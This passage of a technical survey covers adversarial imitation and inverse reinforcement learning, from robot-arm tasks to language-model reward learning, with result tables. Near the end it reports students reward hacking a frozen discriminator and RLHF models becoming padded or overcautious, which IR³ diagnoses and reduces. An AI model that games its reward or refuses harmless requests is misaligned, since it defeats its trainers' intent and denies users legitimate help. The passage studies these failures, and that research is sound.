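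The paper acknowledges that two tasks are too few to say which formula suits human data in general. Its rankings also partly measure which settings help an agent surpass a mediocre demonstrator. The best agent on the human hammer task scored 5.55, on a scale where the demonstrator scores 1, and some of the human recordings had low returns and were probably failures. An agent that far outscores its demonstrator isn't imitating more closely than one that scores 1. The results do support the narrower warning that synthetic demonstrations are a poor substitute for human ones.

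### Recognising the expert by irrelevant details

In all of these tasks, the networks received compact measurements such as joint angles. With camera images, the discriminator can separate expert from learner by details unrelated to the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) used 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated robot arm to lift a red block. When they added blue and green blocks that were irrelevant to the task, standard GAIL failed. Its discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in all 100 demonstrations, so it recognised the expert perfectly whatever the arm did.

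Two checks support this diagnosis. Żołna and colleagues started the learner's training episodes from the positions in the demonstrations, so that the discriminator could not use those positions to tell the two apart, and a version of GAIL did much better. They also ran that version's discriminator on 25 new demonstrations. It scored the original demonstrations close to 1 but the new ones below ½, which means it classified the new ones as the learner's.

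The problem tends to grow as the policy improves. A clumsy arm's movements differ from the expert's in obvious, relevant ways, but once the arm moves well, the discriminator can only use irrelevant differences to tell the two apart.

Their main remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each episode, before the arm has started the task. Anything that distinguishes expert from learner in these frames must be irrelevant to the task. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of them correctly, training reverses the discriminator's objective on those frames so that it unlearns the distinction. *Early stopping*, a second measure, restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful behaviour rare in the learner's data, so success still distinguishes the expert from the learner. They also randomly changed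 the images' brightness, cropped and rotated them, and added noise.

The table gives approximate best returns within 12 hours of training, out of a possible 200. Both methods used early stopping.

| Method | Lifting, distorted images | Lifting, plain images | With extra blocks, distorted images | With extra blocks, plain images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 165 | 115 | 30 | 5 |
| TRAIL | 155 | 165 | 180 | 10 |

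With the extra blocks, neither remedy worked alone. Spectral normalisation, the best regulariser in the study by Orsini and colleagues, improved standard GAIL slightly, but GAIL still failed when the extra blocks were present. Żołna and colleagues explain that a general restriction can't solve this because the discriminator has to locate the red block to give a useful reward, and a network that can do that can locate the other blocks too. TRAIL instead requires the designer to know where irrelevant differences will appear, and it would miss one that first appears halfway through an episode.

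They also tried a reward of 1 for every frame from the expert and 0 for every frame from the learner, which gave no information about how well the arm was behaving. On plain lifting, the agent still reached about half of TRAIL's return, presumably because its memory included the demonstrations. As with Hopper's survival bonus, the agent could get a respectable score without a discriminator that had learned the task.

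*SeMAIL* (2023) deals with a similar shortcut in a running task where the expert and the learner had different videos playing behind them. An earlier method, V-MAIL, passed everything in the image to its discriminator, which gave the learner's behaviour almost no chance of being the expert's. SeMAIL separates out the task-relevant information and gives its discriminator only that, and the discriminator's output moved close to ½. V-MAIL's agent also did poorly at the task itself, which suggests that the separation helped. The discriminator's output alone would be weak evidence, since a discriminator given no information also outputs ½.

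### Doing without the contest

Adversarial training requires many settings, so it is worth checking whether simpler methods do as well. *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning* compares seven methods in one code base, with 20 tuning trials for each method on each task, and recommends trying non-adversarial ones first. The strongest was generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL). Its reward is the average similarity of a state-action pair to the expert's pairs, minus its average similarity to the policy's own. A fixed formula measures similarity, so there is no discriminator to train.

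The scores below are average true returns over five runs in the PyBullet simulator, and aren't comparable with MuJoCo scores.

| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 571 | 787 | 1,078 | 1,107 |
| PPO on the true reward | 936 | 1,299 | 1,114 | 536 |
| Behavioural cloning | 629 | 509 | 1,006 | 220 |
| GMMIL | 591 | 226 | 1,193 | 645 |
| GAIL | 421 | −863 | 13 | 281 |
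| AIRL | 270 | 24 | 445 | 322 |
| FAIRL | 499 | −1,411 | 497 | 519 |

The case against adversarial training is weaker than the table suggests. Two other non-adversarial methods, RED and DRIL, did no better overall than the adversarial ones, so only GMMIL and cloning support the recommendation. Cloning also had plenty of data, since the recordings held a million steps and keeping one in twenty still leaves about 50,000. At the same rate, Orsini and colleagues' 11 demonstrations would leave a few hundred.

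The set-up also lacked things that adversarial methods appear to need. It used PPO, which on Walker reached only half of the demonstrator's return even with the true reward. It left out the absorbing state, which Orsini and colleagues found crucial on tasks including Hopper, Walker and Ant. And it used the reward log D − log(1 − D) for GAIL, which early in training tends to favour ending the episode. GAIL averaged 13 on Hopper, as one would expect if the agent fell immediately, though a low score alone doesn't prove that it did.

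Still, a method is harder to use if it fails without such details. Cloning took 18 seconds to train on Hopper, compared with about 44 minutes for GAIL. GMMIL took nearly an hour and needed over 14 gigabytes of memory, about 25 times as much as GAIL.

### IQ-Learn: one function for policy and reward

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, remove the contest while keeping the maximum-entropy model. Their method learns only the function Q(s,a), the long-run value of an action. Under that model Q determines the policy and the state value V, and therefore also the reward, Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')]. The contest between reward and policy therefore reduces to a single maximisation over Q:

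E_expert[φ(Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')])] − (1 − γ) E[V(s₀)].

The first term raises the implied reward of the expert's steps. The second lowers the value of the starting state s₀, which stops Q from growing everywhere. The function φ penalizes large rewards, for example φ(x) = x − x²/4α, where a larger α means a weaker penalty. In the two-lever problem without a penalty, Q at the maximum is 1.39 higher for the left lever than for the right, which is the reward difference that explains the expert's choices.

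With a finite set of actions, the objective is concave in Q, so every local maximum is global, although this can fail when a neural network represents Q. With continuous actions, the sum over actions that defines V is intractable, so a second network approximates the policy. Training then alternates between two networks again, but the policy is fitted to Q rather than trained to fool a discriminator.

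Garg and colleagues compared the method with others using a single demonstration per task. DAC is the method from *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*.

| Task | GAIL | DAC | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,253 | 3,305 | 3,546 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,080 | 4,081 | 5,077 | 5,098 |
| Walker | 4,014 | 4,108 | 5,134 | 5,275 |
| Ant | 2,299 | 1,438 | 4,363 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 233 | 381 | 5,227 | 5,313 |

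The difference on Humanoid is very large. With 20 demonstrations, IQ-Learn reached or approached the expert's level on three Atari games, while GAIL was still near the level of random play after a million steps. IQ-Learn can also learn from recordings alone, and with one demonstration it matched the expert on Acrobot, a small pendulum task. These comparisons come from IQ-Learn's developers, and *A Pragmatic Look* didn't test the method.

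On Hopper, the rewards that IQ-Learn recovered had a correlation of 0.99 with the true ones. Garg and colleagues nonetheless warn that these rewards depend on the environment's dynamics and don't carry over easily to new environments. The fork with a two-step route on the left and a five-step route on the right shows how both can be true. Suppose the method has found the exact Q, which is −2 for going left. In the original environment, subtracting the value of the next square, −1, gives the true reward of −1, and the same holds for every other step, so the correlation is perfect. If the left route is then blocked, an agent that tries it stays at the junction, whose value is −1.951. The recovered reward for bumping into the wall is −2 + 1.951, or −0.049, because Q was learned when the left route was open. That is the same small penalty as under AIRL's advantage, and in a 50-step episode an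 agent retrained without an entropy bonus would again prefer the wall to the open route.

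## Adversarial reward learning from text demonstrations in language models

IQ-Learn's recovered reward can fail when the environment's dynamics change. But in text generation the dynamics are known and fixed, because a language model writes an answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each to the end of the text. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier et al., 2024) applied inverse reinforcement learning to this setting. More recent studies train a critic against the model's own answers, as GAIL and AIRL do with rollouts.

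### Text as a decision process

The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A trajectory is a complete answer. Its probability under the policy is the product of its token probabilities, which the model computes as it generates the text.

Several assumptions that failed for robots hold for language models. The dynamics are deterministic, so the 2008 maximum-entropy model is exact and the causal-entropy correction changes nothing. The policy's density is available for importance weights or the density-aware discriminator. A reward that has absorbed the effects of the dynamics is also harmless, because appending a token always has the same effect. However, if a user or a software tool writes part of the text, the dynamics are random and unknown again. Transfer in this setting means that the reward works on new prompts or for training a different model.

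The sum over trajectories is even harder to compute for language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵⁰⁰ sequences of 500 tokens. Dynamic programming saved work on road networks because many routes pass through the same junction, but two different texts never lead to the same state. Knowing the policy's density is of limited help because importance weights for whole answers vary enormously, as they did for whole trajectories in GAN-GCL.

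AIRL's way of resolving reward ambiguity doesn't work for language models. Its theorem requires states to be linked through common predecessors, but every text has exactly one predecessor, the same text without its last token. Making the reward depend only on the state doesn't help, because the state after an action contains the action. Demonstrations can determine the total reward of a complete answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but not how that total is spread over the tokens. This doesn't matter for training a policy on whole answers, but it does for using the token scores to find where an argument went wrong.

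A discriminator can separate two sources of text by any consistent difference, such as how often they use bullet points, and the adversarial objective does not favor differences in quality.

### A reward relative to a reference model

Language-model training usually starts from a capable model and tries not to move too far from it. Let x be a prompt, y an answer and π_ref the starting model, called the *reference*. The policy maximises

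E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where β sets the price of moving away. To solve this, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β).

Taking logarithms gives r = β(log π* − log π_ref + log Z). Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term doesn't depend on the policy, so the best policy is π*. Relative entropy IRL has the same form, with a baseline policy in the role of the reference. Maximising the log-probability of the expert's answers under π* gives the familiar gradient,

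∇L = (1/β) (E_expert[∇r] − E_π*[∇r]).

The reward now measures how the expert differs from the reference. Suppose the reference explains 10% of its answers and the expert explains 50%. The odds differ by a factor of 9, so the reward for explaining is β log 9, or 2.2β. If another model already explains half of its answers, tuning it with this reward and the same β will raise that to 90%. The reward transfers to a different model only if the expert was produced by tuning this particular reference, and no such reference exists for a human writer.

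Estimating Z by sampling from the reference is impractical when β is tiny, as it often is. With β = 0.001 and rewards between 0 and 1, the factor exp(r/β) can be as large as e¹⁰⁰⁰. In practice, one therefore trains a policy on the current reward and samples from that policy instead.

### Better answers from a jointly trained critic

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) start from this gradient in *Escaping the Verifier*. Their method, RARO, trains models that write out their reasoning before answering. For these models, the probability of an answer is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so even the likelihood used in behavioural cloning is intractable. Reinforcement learning avoids the sum because it only has to sample reasoning and score the resulting answer.

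In the simplest version, the critic is a language model that reasons about an answer and then labels it "expert" or "policy". The policy's reward is the probability that the critic chooses "expert". The gradient above then trains the critic by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for each correct label. But once the policy's answers resemble the expert's, the critic's labels become random and the policy's rewards become noise.

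RARO therefore gives the critic an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and the critic either picks which one is the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics tasks, the critic's reward for a tie is 0.55, so picking an answer has a higher expected reward only when the critic's chance of being right is above 55%. The policy's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer as the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. The same network serves as both policy and critic, and half of the critic's comparisons use policy answers from earlier in training.

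Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. In the Countdown task, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 provided the demonstrations. For DeepMath, a set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, they used only the final answers. For poetry, they used about 40,000 published poems and had GPT-5 write a prompt for each. GPT-5 also judged whether the model's poem was better than the original.

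| Method | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 7B | Poetry wins, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Preference optimisation (DPO) | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reward from an answer checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

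Supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations is behavioural cloning. DPO trained the model to prefer the expert's answers to its own. RARO beat every method that lacked an answer checker, and on Countdown it nearly matched the method that used one. However, RARO needed more training steps than that method, and each step took 15% to 32% longer.

The same approach works for copying a commercial model that reveals only its text. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and its responses to 200,000 chat prompts as demonstrations. Their discriminator gives each response a score D and minimises

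−log σ(D(teacher's response) − D(student's response)),

where σ is the logistic function. The student's reward is its own score. They call the method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. GPT-4o graded the responses of five student models on four sets of test prompts, and GAD beat supervised fine-tuning in every case. The differences were small. On held-out chat prompts, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. On Dolly, a set of prompts from a different source, fine-tuning lowered its score from 49.1 to 48.2, while GAD raised it to 50.4. Human judges also preferred GAD's responses, in more than half of the pairs for almost every comparison.

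The fine-tuned student shared more short word sequences with the teacher than the GAD student did, yet GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned student lower. Ye and colleagues interpret this to mean that fine-tuning memorises local wording while GAD captures overall style. This is a good result for imitation, but it is not evidence about a reward, and GPT-5-Chat may not have been trained on any single recoverable reward.

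### Whether the critic learns style or correctness

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured the style problem directly. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from written-out expert reasoning. A classifier estimates the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). Despite the method's name, D is an ordinary discriminator and doesn't contain the policy's density as AIRL's does.

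They first used the usual labels, treating expert reasoning as positive examples and the model's own reasoning as negative. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained this way solved 31% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with human solutions, and the learned reward's correlation with correctness was only 0.18. Next they counted the model's own reasoning as positive whenever its final answer matched the expert's. Accuracy rose to 56% and the correlation to 0.47. They then added expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as altered numbers, to the negative examples. Accuracy stayed at 56%, but the reward's correlation with correctness rose to 0.54 and its correlation with formatting fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

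This is good evidence that a plain text discriminator learns the wrong thing, but the remedy changes the problem. On these datasets, an external checker compares the final answer with a reference answer. If the expert is right, comparing it with the expert's final answer is the same check. R-AIRL therefore learns partly from verified outcomes, and its reward estimates whether the reasoning is sound, which isn't necessarily what distinguishes the expert.

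The main experiments used three models and three datasets. MMLU-Pro contains hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects, and MedReason contains medical exam questions. Fanconi and colleagues scored reasoning at the last token only, at every fifteenth token or at every token. The table gives the best of the three results for each case.

| Dataset | Model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL, best version | Reward from an answer checker |
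|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 50.6 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 69.2 | 71.8 |

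R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine cases, although picking the best of its three versions afterwards favours it. The answer checker did best in all nine cases. The table lacks the models' scores before training, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning on the human solutions made them worse at GSM8K. Scoring every token was risky. Qwen2.5-7B trained this way got only 38.4% on GSM8K, less than half its score with the last-token version.

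RARO has less trouble with style on mathematics because its critic receives only final answers. A correct answer from the policy looks much like the expert's, so to identify the expert's answer the critic mostly has to check correctness. Poetry lacks this protection, and the rewards of both policy and critic oscillated during training on it, although the poems improved overall.

### Reusing the critic

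A high task score shows that the critic was useful during training. Some experiments also used the trained critic for another purpose.

Cai and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and used the critic to pick a winner through a knockout tournament. Accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%. In R-AIRL, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 attempts beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases, by up to 17.4 percentage points. Rewards learned with one model or dataset also helped rank the answers of another in all 18 combinations that Fanconi and colleagues tried.

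The critic passed these tests, which are meaningful but easier than the retraining test. Choosing the best of 16 answers can make any given answer at most 16 times as likely, so an absurd answer that the policy almost never writes will almost never be chosen. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and can turn a one-in-a-billion answer into the policy's usual one if its reward is wrongly high.

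Fanconi and colleagues also tested whether the token scores can be used to locate reasoning errors. They put one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best result, the drop was within seven tokens of the error in 86.1% of cases, but chance would give 56%. A stricter version is more convincing, with 65.8% within one token against about 12% by chance. However, the errors were altered numbers and swapped operators, and the classifier had been trained on the same kinds of error. The ability to locate errors probably comes from these corrupted training examples, since the expert's behaviour doesn't determine how reward is spread over tokens.

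Ye and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a retraining test. They fine-tuned a student, froze it, and trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs. Then they froze the discriminator and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps the student was *reward hacking* (exploiting errors in the reward), and it wrote responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. When they trained the two models together, the student stayed stable for thousands of steps.

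The experiment shows that joint training keeps correcting errors that a policy could exploit if the reward were frozen. This discriminator had seen only one version of the student, though, so the experiment leaves open how well the final discriminator from joint training would work. The main experiments in the three studies don't train a new policy on the final, frozen critic. For RARO, it isn't clear which critic to freeze, since Cai and colleagues warn that the critic may prefer vastly different answers at different training steps.

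The formula for GAD's discriminator explains part of this. For teacher distribution p and student distribution q, the ideal score is

D(y) = log p(y) − log q(y) + a constant for each prompt.

If the teacher explains half of its answers and the student explains 10%, explaining earns about 2.2 (log 9) more reward than not explaining. When the student also reaches 50%, the difference is zero. As in GAIL, the reward signal disappears once the student imitates the teacher perfectly.

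*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes this dependence on the student's distribution explicit. It keeps old student responses as negative examples to stabilise the learned reward, while the student still trains on fresh responses. The old responses stop the reward from vanishing, but they also change the behaviour it encourages. Suppose half of the negative examples come from the early student and half from one that already matches the teacher. Overall, 30% of them contain an explanation, and a response with an explanation still gets about 0.85 more reward than one without. A student trained on that reward would start to explain more often than the teacher. The density-aware discriminator would avoid both problems in theory, but for long answers it has to subtract very large and variable log-probabilities.

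### Reconstructing the reward behind a tuned model

The dependence on q is useful if q stays fixed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to identify the objective a language model learned during reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then tune the language model to score highly on it. Reward hacking is common here too. For example, if the reward model slightly favours long answers, the tuned model may become long-winded.

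The method needs samples from the tuned model π_E and from the model before tuning, π_0. It assumes that π_E is π_0 times exp(R), divided by Z. For each prompt, it puts one answer from π_E among K answers from π_0, and trains a reward network R to pick out the tuned model's answer. If answer i is the one from π_E, the probability of the whole set is

π_E(y_i) × (π_0 of all the others) = (exp(R(y_i))/Z) × (π_0 of all the answers).

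Z and the product of the π_0 terms are the same whichever answer came from π_E, so they cancel when one compares the possibilities. What remains is

P(answer i is from π_E) = exp(R(y_i)) / Σ exp(R(y_j)), summed over the K + 1 answers.

If the tuned model's answer has R = 2 and four others have R = 0, this probability is 0.65. Training maximises this probability and requires neither Z nor any token probabilities.

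With K = 1, this is exactly GAD's loss, but the negative examples come from a different source. GAD takes them from its student, which changes at every step and so changes the reward, whereas here they come from π_0, which stays the same. In the example with explanations, the contrastive reward stays at 2.2. There is no adversarial training to become unstable and nothing for the network to forget. The drawback is that no policy trains on R while R can still change, so nothing searches for answers that R wrongly favours. Answers that neither model writes don't appear in the loss.

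R is determined up to a constant for each prompt. It equals the original reward divided by β, so recovering the original reward's scale requires knowing β.

To check the method against known rewards, Beigi and colleagues tuned Llama-2-7B on five existing reward models and reconstructed each from samples. They used K = 4, 50,000 contrastive pairs and a reward network of 98 million parameters. For the retraining test, they trained a new policy from π_0 on the reconstructed reward, with the same settings as the original tuning.

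| True reward model | Rank correlation with the reconstruction | Agreement on pairs of answers | True reward lost by the new policy | New policy's win rate against the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| UltraRM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 0.26 | 45.8% |

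GPT-4 judged the last column, where 50% would mean the two models are equally good. On average, tuning had raised the true reward from 2.15 to 4.55, and the new policy reached 4.41, or 94% of the gain. This is much stronger evidence of reward recovery than in the other language-model studies, because the true reward is known and the new policy trained on a frozen copy.

Some of the paper's claims go beyond its figures. The text puts the rank correlation at 0.89 or more for every reward model, but that is the highest value in the table. It also calls the new policies functionally indistinguishable from the tuned models. Yet the average KL divergence from the tuned model was 0.0458 before retraining and 0.024 after it, so about half of the difference in behaviour remained. (The divergences are themselves uncertain, since different tables print the same result as 0.021 and 0.21.)

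The retraining test was also easy, because the new policy started from π_0, whose answers were the negative examples, and moved towards π_E, whose answers were the positive ones. For most of its training, it therefore produced answers similar to those the reward network had been trained on. A new robot policy, by contrast, starts with random actions that may not appear in any recording. A harder test would tune a different base model on the reconstructed reward, or let the policy move further from π_0 than the original tuning did.

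A separate reward isn't needed just to copy the tuned model. DPO, with the tuned model's answers as the preferred ones, reached a true reward of 4.52 and a win rate of 49.6%, slightly better than the reconstruction. Supervised fine-tuning on the same answers reached 3.78 and 38.5%.

Beigi and colleagues learn a reward in order to inspect it. They split each reward score into parts using a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a sum of a few features. They then look for features that contribute unusually large amounts to the scores of known examples of reward hacking. For a model that had learned to write long answers, they found 22 such features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. Further tuning an overcautious model with a penalty on the suspect features cut its refusals of harmless requests from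 23.4% to 8.2%. Its refusals of harmful requests rose slightly, from 89.8% to 91.2%.

In these experiments, the reconstructed reward is valuable because it reproduces the flaws of the reward used in tuning. For example, if the original reward favours padding, a faithful reconstruction does too. To separate the flaws from what the developers intended, the method needs about 100 to 500 labelled examples of the bad behaviour, so someone must already know what to look for. It also needs samples from the model before tuning, which companies that sell access to a tuned model often don't provide.
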